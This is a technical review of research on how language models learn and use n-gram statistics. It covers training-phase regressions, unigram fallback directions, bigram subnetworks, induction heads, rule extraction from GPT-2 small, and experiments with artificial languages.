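*Language Model Behavioral Phases* covers far more models than the earlier studies, with 1,418 checkpoints from models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on two corpora. Besides Pythia and GPT-2-style models, it includes 18 small networks trained for the study: six transformers, six Mamba models, and six models that use RWKV, a modern recurrent design. Each transformer has a Mamba and an RWKV counterpart trained on the same text in the same order.

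The study's main analysis uses about 78,000 words, each from a different web sentence that appears in neither training corpus. For each checkpoint, the study fits a formula for the probability that the model gives to these words:

log P(model) = *a* + *b*₁ × log P(unigram) + *b*₂ × log P(5-gram) + *b*₃ × similarity

The 5-gram probabilities come from infini-gram counts with Stupid Backoff. Similarity measures how close the word is in meaning to the earlier words in the sentence, using vectors from a separate program. The numbers *a*, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are the same for all words but differ between checkpoints.

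Every model went through the same phases. The weight on word frequency rose sharply at first, while the weight on the 5-gram probability stayed at zero or slightly below. Then the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose, and finally both leveled off. From step 80 on, the log-probabilities of the specially trained networks correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even across designs. Mamba has no attention, so attention can't cause the phases. The prediction task is a more likely cause, though the specially trained networks ran for only 4,000 steps.

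The formula's R² peaked between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model, which is the source of the claim that simple statistics explain up to 98% of the variance in what language models predict. Each model reached its peak when the weight on word frequency was highest, which makes a high R² almost automatic. If a model ignored the context and always predicted from word frequencies, the left side of the formula would equal log P(unigram) for every word and R² would be exactly 1. The 98% figure therefore describes models at about the stage where Chang and colleagues' models kept repeating "of the first".

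After the peak, the fit dropped sharply and then levelled off. It dropped most for the largest models. After the first few dozen training steps (128 for the smallest model), the fit stayed at or above 0.5 for every model.

An R² of 0.5 leaves half the variance in the model's log-probabilities unexplained. Suppose the log-probabilities a model gives to words have a standard deviation of 3 nats. With an R² of 0.98, the formula's typical error would be 0.42 nats, which puts the probability off by a factor of about 1.5. With an R² of 0.5, the typical error would be 2.1 nats, or a factor of about 8. A formula that inaccurate couldn't replace the model, but it does show that word frequency and 5-gram counts still help predict what a finished model will do.

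### How much the regression says about n-grams

The choice of words favours simple statistics in some ways. Each word has only a single sentence as context, so the model can't use anything from earlier paragraphs. The sentences contain no capital letters after the first word, which rules out most names, and longest-match lookup did badly on names. Every word is a single token, which removes many rare words, though it also puts n-grams at a disadvantage by removing word endings, which they predict very well. Only about 100 of the 1,418 checkpoints belong to models with a billion parameters or more.

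An earlier regression by Chang and colleagues used sequences of 128 tokens and no measure of similarity in meaning. Word frequency alone explained 27% of the variance in surprisal late in training, and adding the 5-gram probability brought this to 59%. Four more predictors, including the length of the context and the word's part of speech, added only two percentage points. So n-gram statistics can explain more than half of the variance even when the context is longer than a sentence. But these models had 124 million parameters, and the larger study suggests that the share would be lower for bigger ones.

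The similarity term, which isn't an n-gram statistic, compares a word with all the earlier words in the sentence, even when the combination never occurs in the corpus. Its weight stayed positive throughout training, even with the n-gram terms in the formula.

A more serious limit is that the regressions fit about as well when the study used n-gram counts from the corpus that each model had *not* trained on. Both corpora consist largely of ordinary English, so their counts for common phrases will be similar. The regressions therefore can't show whether a model depends on the counts in its own training text or has just learned what English is like, and can't establish that models reproduce their training data.

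The study also finds that the weight on word frequency stays above zero in fully trained models, and takes this as a sign that they give common words too much probability compared with 5-gram counts. But some of the remaining weight may reflect good estimation rather than bias. Raw 5-gram estimates are unreliable for rare contexts, which is why interpolated n-gram models mix in shorter contexts. A well-calibrated model would differ from the raw estimates in the same direction as these interpolated models.

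Larger models moved further from word frequency and put more weight on the 5-gram term than small ones did. The formula as a whole fitted them worse, so more of their predictions must come from other things they had learned. At this stage they also already scored higher than small models on standard benchmarks. According to a conference poster for the same study, benchmark scores mostly improve after the models have learned 5-gram statistics, but the poster does not settle whether a model has to learn those statistics first.

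### Word frequency as a fallback in finished models

A transformer multiplies its final vector by a matrix to get a score for every token. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in the space of these vectors that, when multiplied by the matrix, gives a good approximation of the unigram distribution, the earliest statistic models learn. They found such a direction in every model they examined, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In Pythia, it formed within a few hundred to a few thousand training steps.

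How far the final vector points in this direction gives a number λ for each prediction, and the prediction can then be written as

P(*w* | context) ∝ P(unigram)(*w*)^λ × *L*(*w*)

where *L*(*w*) stands for everything else. Take two tokens with the same *L*, one of which is 100 times as common as the other. If λ is 1, the common token is 100 times as likely. If λ is 0.5 it is ten times as likely, and if λ is 0 the two are equally likely.

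On Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the context grew. When Liu, Arora and colleagues shuffled the tokens, λ stayed high, so the fall depends on coherent text, not just on length. When they spliced two articles together, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. Larger models generally settled at lower values. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, λ went slightly below zero, and a negative value favours rare tokens over common ones.

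Finished models seem to fall back on word frequency when the context gives them little to go on. But a λ of zero doesn't prove that word frequency has no influence, because *L* can still favour common words. Although any vector can be split into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder at right angles to it, the scores from the two parts may be related. Changing λ gives better evidence that the direction matters, because it affects what models do. Lowering it improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems, while raising it made them worse.

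### Comparisons with human readers

People spend less time looking at words that are easy to predict, so psychologists use language models to estimate reading times. Better models gave better estimates for some years, but more recently, larger models and models trained for longer have given worse ones. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading time mostly reflects short n-gram statistics, and that better models estimate it less well because their predictions no longer follow those statistics as closely.

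One study used eye-tracking data from 470 people who read 55 passages and 14 people who read a novel. On the passages, unigram and bigram surprisal generally correlated with reading time more strongly than surprisal from longer n-grams did. For checkpoints from three families of models, the study also measured how strongly the model's surprisal correlated with bigram surprisal and with reading time. These two correlations rose and fell together. For the time a reader first spends on a word before moving on, the correlation between the two was 0.967 to 0.993 in every family and both datasets. In Pythia, both peaked near step 1,000.

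Those numbers are correlations between two sets of correlations, so they don't mean that bigrams predict reading time almost perfectly. Any two quantities that rise early in training and fall later will tend to correlate, whatever the cause. But in Pythia the same calculation with unigram surprisal gave only 0.38 for the novel and 0.74 for the passages, so the timing fits bigrams better than word frequency. Another explanation is that large models are trained on so much text that they predict rare words better than people can. Both explanations could be true, since getting better at predicting rare words is one way for a model to diverge from n-gram predictions.

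The trend reverses when people have time to think. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* compares models' predictions with the next words that at least 100 people supplied for each of 3,085 sentence openings. Larger models generally matched people's answers better, while Pythia's correlation with Wikipedia 5-grams fell from 0.57 to 0.44 as the models got larger. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the top five continuations from the 160-million-parameter Pythia include "new", which could follow "a" almost anywhere. The 2.8-billion-parameter version has "colony" in its top five, and people's answers include "hive", "swarm" and "nest".

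Michaelov and Levy's account of reading could explain why the two tasks differ. A reader's first look at a word usually lasts less than a quarter of a second, and the reader starts preparing the next eye movement before fully putting together the meaning of the preceding words. Someone completing a sentence doesn't have this time limit.

Removing duplicate documents from the Pile before training also lowered Pythia's correlation with 5-gram scores, especially in small models. Repeated passages may therefore be one reason models follow n-gram counts. The counts came from Wikipedia, and the correlations might be higher with counts from the models' own training text. Even so, people's answers had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the same scores. Pythia-2.8B, a small model by current standards, had moved only part of the way from n-gram statistics towards what people write.

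## N-gram rules found inside transformers

The evidence so far comes mostly from what models predict. Finding out how they make these predictions requires examining the networks themselves. Some researchers have proved what transformers can compute. Others have extracted rules from trained weights, or removed parts of a network to see what stops working.

### Storing an n-gram model in a transformer

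Each attention layer contains several parallel heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that for any n-gram model, some transformer gives exactly the same probability to every text. One of their constructions uses a single layer with n−1 heads.

To copy a trigram model, one head puts all its weight on the last token and the other puts all its weight on the token before it. Each token's vector is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token it is, so after "the tired" the two heads together identify the pair. The network turns their outputs into a longer list, with one entry for every possible pair and a single 1 for "the tired". Each column of the output matrix holds the logarithms of one pair's trigram probabilities, so multiplying the matrix by this list picks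 out the column for "the tired". The softmax, a transformer's usual last step, then turns the logarithms back into probabilities.

This is a table of counts in another form, and it is just as large. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the list for a trigram model has about 2.5 billion entries. The vectors in GPT-2 small have 768 entries, so a real network would have to compress the table severely. The proof also needs heads that can give a token a weight of exactly zero, while heads in ordinary transformers always give every token some weight. Svete and Cotterell expect that ordinary heads can come close, but they don't prove it.

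Svete and Cotterell also describe two other ways a transformer can implement an n-gram model. A transformer with n−1 layers and one head per layer can copy each token's identity forward one place at a time, and a single head in a single layer is enough if the processing after it is more complicated. A network could therefore be an n-gram model even without separate heads that look back exactly one, two and three places. They don't suggest that practical models use any of these constructions.

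In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers learn n-gram models through training. They generated strings from random n-gram models, trained small transformers on 50,000 strings each, and measured the KL divergence between the true model and the trained one. Some of the random models had arbitrary probabilities, so the probabilities for one context gave no information about those for another. In the rest, a shared formula produced the probabilities from the symbols in the context, so similar contexts had similar continuations.

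| Source of the strings | Counts | Small fixed-window network | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary 6-gram model, 8 symbols | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
| Arbitrary 6-gram model, 16 symbols | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Shared-formula 6-gram model, 16 symbols | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Shared-formula 8-gram model, 256 symbols | 67.6 | 9.1 | 16.9 |
| Shared-formula 12-gram model, 256 symbols | 89.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

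An arbitrary 6-gram model over eight symbols has only 32,768 contexts, but the transformers still learned it badly, and counting did much better. The transformers beat counting only when contexts had something in common and there were too many of them to count. The transformers and datasets were small, but the result suggests that transformers are poor at storing arbitrary tables. When a language model's predictions match n-gram counts, the model has probably learned regularities that many contexts share, plus some exceptions.

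### Bigrams and skip-trigrams in the smallest networks

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained very small transformers on text and examined their weights to work out what they had learned. To make this analysis possible, they left out the MLPs, the small neural networks that normally follow attention in each layer.

A transformer with no layers has only a matrix that turns the current token into a vector and another that turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. Earlier tokens can't affect the result, so it can at best approximate the bigram log-probabilities. Every transformer contains this same direct path, which in larger ones seems to supply bigrams that general grammar rules don't cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

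A single attention layer adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, rules of the form "source … current token → next token", with a gap of any length after the source. Each head is equivalent to two large tables. One holds a score for every pair of current token and source token, which determines how much attention the source gets. The other lists how much attending to each source raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. One network's tables contain the rule "Israel … K → nes", which fits "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

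Suppose a head has learned from "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current token is "in", the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.6, and when it is "at", a weight of 0.5. The second table says that "keep" adds 4 to the score of "mind" and 3 to the score of "bay". (The numbers are invented.) Multiplying the weights by these effects gives the head's contribution:

| Context | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
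| --- | --- | --- |
| "keep … in" | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| "keep … at" | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The head promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Adding 1.8 to the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" multiplies its odds by about six. The head can't promote the two correct phrases without the two wrong ones, because the current token affects only how much attention "keep" gets, not which next tokens "keep" promotes. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their networks.

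Other parts of the network may correct the error, for instance if the direct path makes "bay" less likely after every "in". But a table of trigram counts wouldn't contain the error, since people hardly ever write "keep in bay". Errors like this show that even a one-layer transformer stores a compressed approximation of the statistics, and that the compression causes the mistakes.

Most heads in these networks also copied tokens, which has little to do with particular word combinations. In one network, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. If "Ralph" appeared earlier in the text, it became more likely wherever a name would fit. With a second attention layer, heads can build on the output of earlier heads. This makes induction heads possible, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Elhage and colleagues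 compare the two-layer network to a program running an algorithm, and the one-layer network to a lookup table.

### How counts get into the weights

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for what the weights look like after the first few steps of training. Their transformer again has no MLPs. Its weights start at or near zero, so at first it gives each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/*V*. Each time token *j* follows token *i* in the training text, training strengthens the output weight from *i* to *j* and weakens the weights from *i* to all other tokens. Averaged over the corpus, the change is proportional to

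*B*(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) × (P(*j* | *i*) − 1/*V*)

where P(*i*) is how common *i* is and P(*j* | *i*) is the bigram probability. In the toy corpus ("the dog slept", "the dog ate", "the cat slept", "the tired cat slept"), nine tokens have a successor. Four of these are "the", and "dog" follows two of them, so the weight from "the" to "dog" grows in proportion to 4/9 × (1/2 − 1/6), or 0.15. "Cat" always follows "tired", but "tired" occurs only once, so that weight grows more slowly, in proportion to 1/9 × (1 − 1/6), or 0.09.

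The attention weights depend on two further statistics. The first, interchangeability, measures how much two tokens tend to follow the same tokens. "Dog" and "cat" are partly interchangeable because both follow "the", while "dog" and "slept" never follow the same word. The second measures how often one token appears anywhere before another, as "pond" does before "fish" in TinyStories. Interchangeability can be calculated from bigram counts alone, but an ordinary bigram model doesn't use it. From the first steps of training, a transformer's weights therefore contain counts in a form that can transfer information from "cat" to "dog".

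Im and colleagues checked the formulas on a three-layer network, using TinyStories cut down to its 3,000 most common words. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights differ only in overall size. With a low learning rate, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. The proof covers only about the first five steps at the lower rate, so the formulas held for much longer than the proof guarantees. But a loss of 5.35 is a perplexity of about 210, so the network was still a very poor predictor.

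In Pythia-1.4B, which has MLPs and ordinary training, the relations between tokens matched the formulas closely at first. The match weakened over the first 512 steps, starting in the earlier layers. This is roughly when Pythia's predictions stop matching word frequencies.

### Removing the bigrams from a finished model

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for bigrams in fully trained GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. They kept the trained weights fixed and multiplied each by a number between 0 and 1. A training procedure then adjusted these numbers to minimize

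cross-entropy between the bigram distribution and the model's output + λ × share of weights kept

The first term rewards output that looks like bigram predictions, and the second penalizes every weight the procedure keeps. The procedure gradually forces each weight's number to 0 or 1. The weights with a 1 form the subnetwork, and the procedure switches off the rest.

The surprisal of a subnetwork with 0.17% of Pythia 1B's weights had a correlation of 0.959 with bigram surprisal, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The correlation rose with subnetwork size and levelled off at about 10 million weights in every model. Most of the subnetworks' weights are in MLPs, with the largest group in the first layer.

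The percentage excludes the two matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, which the procedure always kept whole. In Pythia 1B, these matrices hold about 200 million parameters, while 0.17% of the remaining parameters is about 1.4 million. Much of the bigram information may therefore be in the matrices, as it is in the network without attention, and the subnetwork may mostly connect one to the other. Chang and Bergen's results with untrained models also suggest this. When models with random weights received the two matrices from a trained model, the procedure could find subnetworks in them that matched bigrams well.

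Chang and Bergen also measured how far the vectors at each layer of GPT-2 large would have to rotate to match those at the end, which the model uses to make its prediction. The typical rotation was 70.5 degrees before the first layer and 46.3 degrees after it. The first layer makes a large part of the change from representing the current token to representing the next one. The bigram subnetworks reproduce this step, while random subnetworks of the same size reproduce it weakly or not at all.

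Removing the bigram subnetwork from a full model makes the model repeat a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same layers has almost no effect. The loss rises about as much without the bigram subnetwork as it does without a slightly larger subnetwork that the same procedure picked to preserve the model's own predictions.

These weights are clearly essential, but the damage doesn't show that the model relies on bigram statistics. A model that lost only its bigrams could still predict from the rest of the context, so its text should get worse without collapsing. The collapse suggests that the subnetwork performs a conversion that all later layers depend on, even for predictions unrelated to bigrams. Separating the role of bigram statistics from that of the conversion would require changing what the model has stored about particular bigrams while leaving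 the conversion intact.

The subnetworks also persist after the whole model stops behaving like a bigram model. In Pythia 1B, they were most compact around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. By the end of training, a subnetwork of 500,000 weights reached a correlation of only 0.919, down from 0.949. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had partly reused these weights for more subtle predictions.

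Single neurons can hold bigram rules too. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded when the MLP neurons of Meta's OPT models were active. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it responded to between one and five tokens almost every time those tokens occurred, and to almost nothing else. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons. One detector responds to "weather", with or without a capital letter, and promotes "patterns" and "conditions". Larger models had more token detectors and more neurons that specialize in particular bigrams and trigrams, so such rules don't seem to disappear as models grow.

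More than 80% of the detectors also lower the score of the token that activates them. Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing the current token to make room for the next one. A bigram model would also give the current token a low probability of coming next, because few words directly follow themselves.

### Three kinds of rule in GPT-2 small

A rule that links distant tokens requires attention, while detecting a single token does not. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* derives such rules for GPT-2 small. Individual numbers in a transformer's vectors rarely mean anything, so the study uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Each direction is a feature, and one might be active on words for vehicles. The study uses 24,576 features to describe the input to a layer and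 another 2,048 to describe the output of each attention head.

The activation of one of a head's output features at the current token is

activation = σ( Σ *a*(*i*) × *v*(*i*) )

The sum runs over all tokens *i* so far. The number *v*(*i*) is how far token *i* pushes the feature up or down, and σ turns low totals into zero. The attention weight *a*(*i*) comes from a score *s*(*i*) for how well token *i* matches the current token:

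*a*(*i*) = exp(*s*(*i*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*j*))

A **skip-gram rule** applies when an earlier token has both a high *s* and a positive *v*. One feature in the first layer activates at "then" if "If" appeared earlier, as in "If you want to take the risk, then". The gap between the two tokens can be any length, whereas each of Nguyen's wildcards stands for exactly one token.

**Absence rules** arise because attention weights sum to 1, so a token with a high *s* takes weight away from all the others, even if its own *v* is close to zero. Another first-layer feature activates at "com" after "://", which usually means the end of a web address. The token "twitter" attracts even more attention from "com" than "://" does, but its *v* is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". If "://" gets 80% of the attention in an ordinary address, the total is 0.095. If "twitter" then takes 50% and leaves "://" with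 40%, the total drops to 0.044. The rule is "'://' … 'com', unless 'twitter' appears".

In a **counting rule**, a feature's activation depends on how many times a token occurs. Suppose the word "games" has an exp(*s*) of 1 and the values for all the other tokens add up to 4. One "games" gets a fifth of the attention, two together get a third and four get half. If the feature needs more than 30% to activate, it stays inactive until the second "games". One feature in the first layer does respond more strongly when "games" occurs several times, though the study found only a few clear cases. If one kind of token has a positive *v* and another has a negative *v*, the outcome can also depend on which is more frequent.

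The study tested the skip-gram rules on 100 features from each head. For each feature, it took the passages that activated the feature most strongly and an equal number of random passages that didn't activate it. It then predicted that the feature would be active wherever at least one rule from a list matched. Precision is the share of these predictions that are right, and recall is the share of actual activations that the rules match. A list that matched every passage would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so high recall alone doesn't show that the rules predict a feature well.

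About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, and longer lists did better. Choosing rules by their effect on a small set of texts, rather than by weights alone, gave higher recall with fewer rules but lower precision. The fit got worse in higher layers, where features also needed more rules. The test was fairly lenient because it left out weak activations and because random passages rarely resemble the right pattern closely enough to cause false alarms. A list that predicted no activations also got a precision of 100%.

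The study found absence rules for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer and for a majority across all layers. This estimate is rough because it is based only on each feature's strongest skip-gram rule and whether some other token could draw attention away from it. In real text, such a token was present in only 5% to 25% of the passages that matched the skip-gram. But inserting one to four copies of it in front of a passage lowered the activation further with each copy. This is better evidence than the weights alone because it shows that the rule changes what the network does.

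The description is readable but long. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 295,000 output features in total. At 100 rules per feature, describing the attention heads alone takes more than 29 million rules, in a model with 124 million parameters.

### From rules to predictions

A rule for a feature doesn't by itself predict a word. The study illustrates its rules with "Vancouver … speaks → English", but it extracts only the left-hand side. The right-hand side is a feature, and the study doesn't assign any tokens to it. The feature's effect on the next token depends on the other heads, the MLPs and the later layers, which the rules don't cover. Even with good rules for every head, we still wouldn't know how often GPT-2 small's first choice follows from them.

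In the first layer, the features in these rules correspond closely to tokens, so one can search a corpus for a pattern such as "If … then". In higher layers, the features represent whatever the earlier layers have computed, so the rules aren't necessarily about words. These rules resemble the rules over word categories that Nguyen speculated about, and no simple count in the corpus corresponds to them. Even for the first layer, the study doesn't compare the strength of a rule with how often the pattern occurs in the training text, so it shows that the rules have the form of n-grams but not that they reflect n-gram statistics.

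GPT-2 small is also old, and tiny by current standards. The bigram subnetworks come from models with at most a billion parameters. The OPT study included models with up to 66 billion, but it looked at neurons one at a time. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed a method for reading n-gram tables directly from the weights of larger models, without using any text, and applied it to the GPT, Llama and OLMo families.

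The method relies on each attention or MLP block adding its output to the vector it received. If all the blocks were linear, the network could be expanded into a sum of paths. A network with two blocks would have four paths, which go through neither block, only the first, only the second, or both. Real blocks aren't linear, so Chen and colleagues replace them with polynomial approximations and collect what is left over in a remainder. They then run every token in the vocabulary through a few short paths, which gives a table of bigrams. Paths through attention give skip-n-grams in the same way. Researchers can use these tables to compare checkpoints or to see what further training has changed in a model.

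The n-gram tables cover only a small part of the network, however. The number of paths doubles with each block, so even GPT-2 small, with 24 blocks, has almost 17 million. Using more accurate polynomials doesn't necessarily shrink the remainder, and Chen and colleagues describe their expansions as ways to rewrite a network, not as approximations to it. An expansion can come very close to the full model's scores, but it may need many paths besides the n-gram ones to do so. To show that a large model predicts from its n-gram tables, researchers would have to run it on those paths alone and compare the resulting next-token distributions with the full model's on ordinary text.

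## Experiments with artificial languages

Nobody knows the true statistics of natural text, so when a model's prediction differs from the n-gram counts, the counts may be too sparse or the model may be using some other method. An artificial language removes much of this uncertainty because researchers write the rules that generate the text and therefore know the exact probability of every next token. They can also choose rules that make corpus counts useless and test whether a transformer still predicts well.

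The random n-gram models in the previous section were also artificial languages, each using a single table of probabilities for every string in a training set. In the experiments in this section, either the table changes with every prompt or the text comes from a grammar with hidden structure.

### Copying nonsense

The simplest invented text is a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice, such as "dax wug fep mip dax wug fep mip". No method can predict the first half better than chance. Corpus counts don't help with the second half, because "dax wug" occurs nowhere in the corpus. The second half can be predicted only from the prompt, where "wug" came after "dax" the first time.

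*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their ability to continue such sequences. In small networks this takes two steps. First, another head in an early layer copies each token's identity into the next token's vector, so the vector at the first "wug" also records "dax". Then, in a later layer, the induction head at the second "dax" attends to the first "wug", because its vector records "dax" as the previous token, and copies "wug" into the prediction.

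*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the second layer is necessary because attention has nothing to match between "wug" and the second "dax" until the first step is done.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it isn't a stored table of n-grams. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training, at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improves. They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the improvement. For large models, their evidence is mainly correlational.

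### A new Markov chain in every prompt

Copying needs only one earlier match. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, tested whether transformers can also estimate probabilities from a prompt. They generated each training sequence from a new Markov chain, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain had two or three symbols, and its probabilities were drawn at random, with all values equally likely.

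Take the two-symbol prompt "b a b b a b b a". Different methods give these probabilities that "b" comes next:

| Method | Probability of "b" |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform guess | 0.50 |
| Bigram counts over the whole training corpus | 0.41 |
| Symbol frequencies in the prompt | 0.63 |
| Bigram counts in the prompt, add one | 0.75 |

The corpus counts mix all the chains together, so they show only that a symbol tends to repeat. Chains that often repeat a symbol also produce more of it, so the figure isn't 0.50. In the prompt, both earlier occurrences of "a" are followed immediately by "b", so adding one to each count gives a probability of 3/4 that "b" comes next. Add-one smoothing works badly for English, but here it is close to the best possible method because all values of the transition probabilities were equally likely to begin with.

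The transformers had two attention layers and no MLPs. At first they gave every symbol equal probability. They then predicted from the symbol frequencies in the prompt for a long time, with little improvement, before switching quickly to the prompt's bigram statistics. By the end of training, heads in the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and heads in the second attended to every symbol that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. This is an induction head that averages over all matches. Transformers with one layer never switched to bigram statistics.

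When each symbol in a chain depended on the previous two, the networks' predictions went through four stages, from uniform guesses to unigrams, then bigrams, then trigrams. Pythia's predictions on natural text go through a similar order, but they match n-gram counts from a corpus, while these networks use counts from the prompt.

The unigram stage doesn't seem to help transformers learn bigrams. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains whose symbol frequencies carry no information, the networks learned the bigram method much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

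### Why training pauses at shorter n-grams

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, offer an explanation for the long pauses. Training changes each weight in proportion to

average over texts of Σ (predicted P(*w*) − true P(*w*)) × (effect of the weight on log P(*w*))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens *w*. Suppose that in one chain, "b" follows "a a" 80% of the time and "b a" 40% of the time, and that the two contexts are equally common. A network that uses only the last symbol predicts 60% in both cases. Its prediction is 20 points too low after "a a" and 20 points too high after "b a".

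If every weight has the same effect in both cases, the two errors cancel and training doesn't change the weights. Varre and colleagues prove that this is nearly true when a transformer has learned a shorter n-gram method. The head that could fetch the earlier symbol is switched off, so a tiny change to its weights doesn't yet affect the prediction.

In one experiment, a two-layer network learned trigrams over five symbols. Both heads in its first layer initially spread their attention evenly, then focused on the previous symbol, and the loss stopped falling. Much later, one head shifted to the symbol before that, and the loss dropped again.

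The proof requires infinitely long prompts and very large weights. It also doesn't cover how long the pause lasts or how training escapes it. Varre and colleagues suggest random noise and the curvature of the loss as likely causes of the escape.

### Partial matches in the prompt

Exact matches become rare in a prompt even sooner than in a corpus. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that an induction head can also use partial matches, much as classical smoothing does. For a context of two tokens, the head gives each earlier position the weight

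exp(β₁ × [last token matches] + β₂ × [token before it matches])

where each bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The prediction is each next token's share of the total weight. If β₁ and β₂ are both 2, a full match has a weight of about 55 and a half match about 7. Suppose that a prompt contains one full match, which comes before "a", and ten half matches, which all come before "b". The head gives "a" a probability of about 42%, while longest-match lookup would give it 100%. With very large values of β, the head would do the same as the lookup.

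A half match can skip the last token and match only the one before it, which corresponds to a wildcard in Nguyen's rules. But a fixed formula sets the weights here, so nobody has to choose a rule after seeing the prediction.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on chains with only five symbols, in which contexts with the same last token have similar continuations. A network with only β₁ and β₂ left to train did as well as fully trained transformers. The trained transformers also spread their attention over full and partial matches as the formula predicts. The networks learned to give more weight to the last token than to the one before it.

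### Languages with hidden states

Counting n-grams is the right way to predict a Markov chain, but it is only an approximation for the languages used in *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from a new, randomly built automaton, a machine that moves between hidden states and produces a symbol with each move. Suppose a machine produces "a" or "b", then any number of "x"s, then "c" if it started with "a" or "d" if it started with "b". Someone who has worked out the machine knows that a string starting "a x x x" must end in "c", but trigram counts can't be used to choose between "c" and "d" because they take into account only the previous two symbols, which are both "x".

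Transformers learned these languages better than nine other kinds of network. In an eight-layer transformer, two heads passed along the previous two symbols, and a later head, which Akyürek and colleagues call an n-gram head, attended to whatever had followed the same two symbols earlier in the prompt. This head didn't seem to pick out symbols that the machine had produced from the same hidden state.

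They also measured the variational distance between a 12-layer transformer's predictions and those of other methods:

| Compared with | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| Small neural network that sees only unigram, bigram and trigram frequencies in the prompt | 0.16 |
| Trigram counts in the prompt, with backoff | 0.21 |
| Standard algorithm for inferring the machine | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | 0.36 |

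The transformer's predictions were much closer to those from n-gram counts than to the true probabilities. A two-layer transformer was closer to bigram counts (0.20) than to trigram counts (0.25), so the deeper network used longer contexts. The comparison covers only the first 100 symbols of each prompt, which may be too few to identify the machine that produced them. There is no known efficient method for calculating the best prediction from those symbols, so the transformer's distance of 0.36 from the true probabilities doesn't show how much better it could have done.

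The transformers' internal vectors also contained some information about the hidden states. A classifier identified whether two positions came from the same state more accurately from these vectors than from those of the other networks. So a network whose predictions closely match the counts may still have partly learned the structure of the machine.

### Prompt matching on natural text

Longest-match lookup in a corpus doesn't use repetition within the prompt. In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) added a hand-built induction head to the ∞-gram model and called the combination Induction-Gram. This was an earlier version of their paper on the generalized induction head.

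The added head compares the end of the prompt with every earlier stretch of the prompt and counts what came next, giving more weight to similar stretches, meaning those likely to have the same continuation. For example, if a prompt mentions "Mr. and Mrs. Smith", later mentions "Mrs. Smith", and ends in "Mr.", exact matching would find "and", but fuzzy matching can treat "Mrs." as similar to "Mr." and find "Smith".

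The table compares accuracy with and without prompt matching. The last column divides the gain from prompt matching by the original gap in accuracy between the lookup and a neural model. The neural model is GPT-2 for the smaller corpus and Llama-2 7B for the larger one.

| Lookup corpus | Test text | Lookup alone | Induction-Gram | Neural model | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
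| OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | Pile | 22.7% | 42.7% | 52.3% | 68% |
| | BabyLM | 16.7% | 41.8% | 46.9% | 83% |
| | FineWeb | 25.5% | 27.2% | 39.0% | 13% |
| Pile training set, 383 billion tokens | Pile | 49.2% | 50.3% | 64.4% | 7% |
| | BabyLM | 33.5% | 49.4% | 62.2% | 55% |
| | FineWeb | 39.3% | 38.0% | 57.1% | none (slight loss) |

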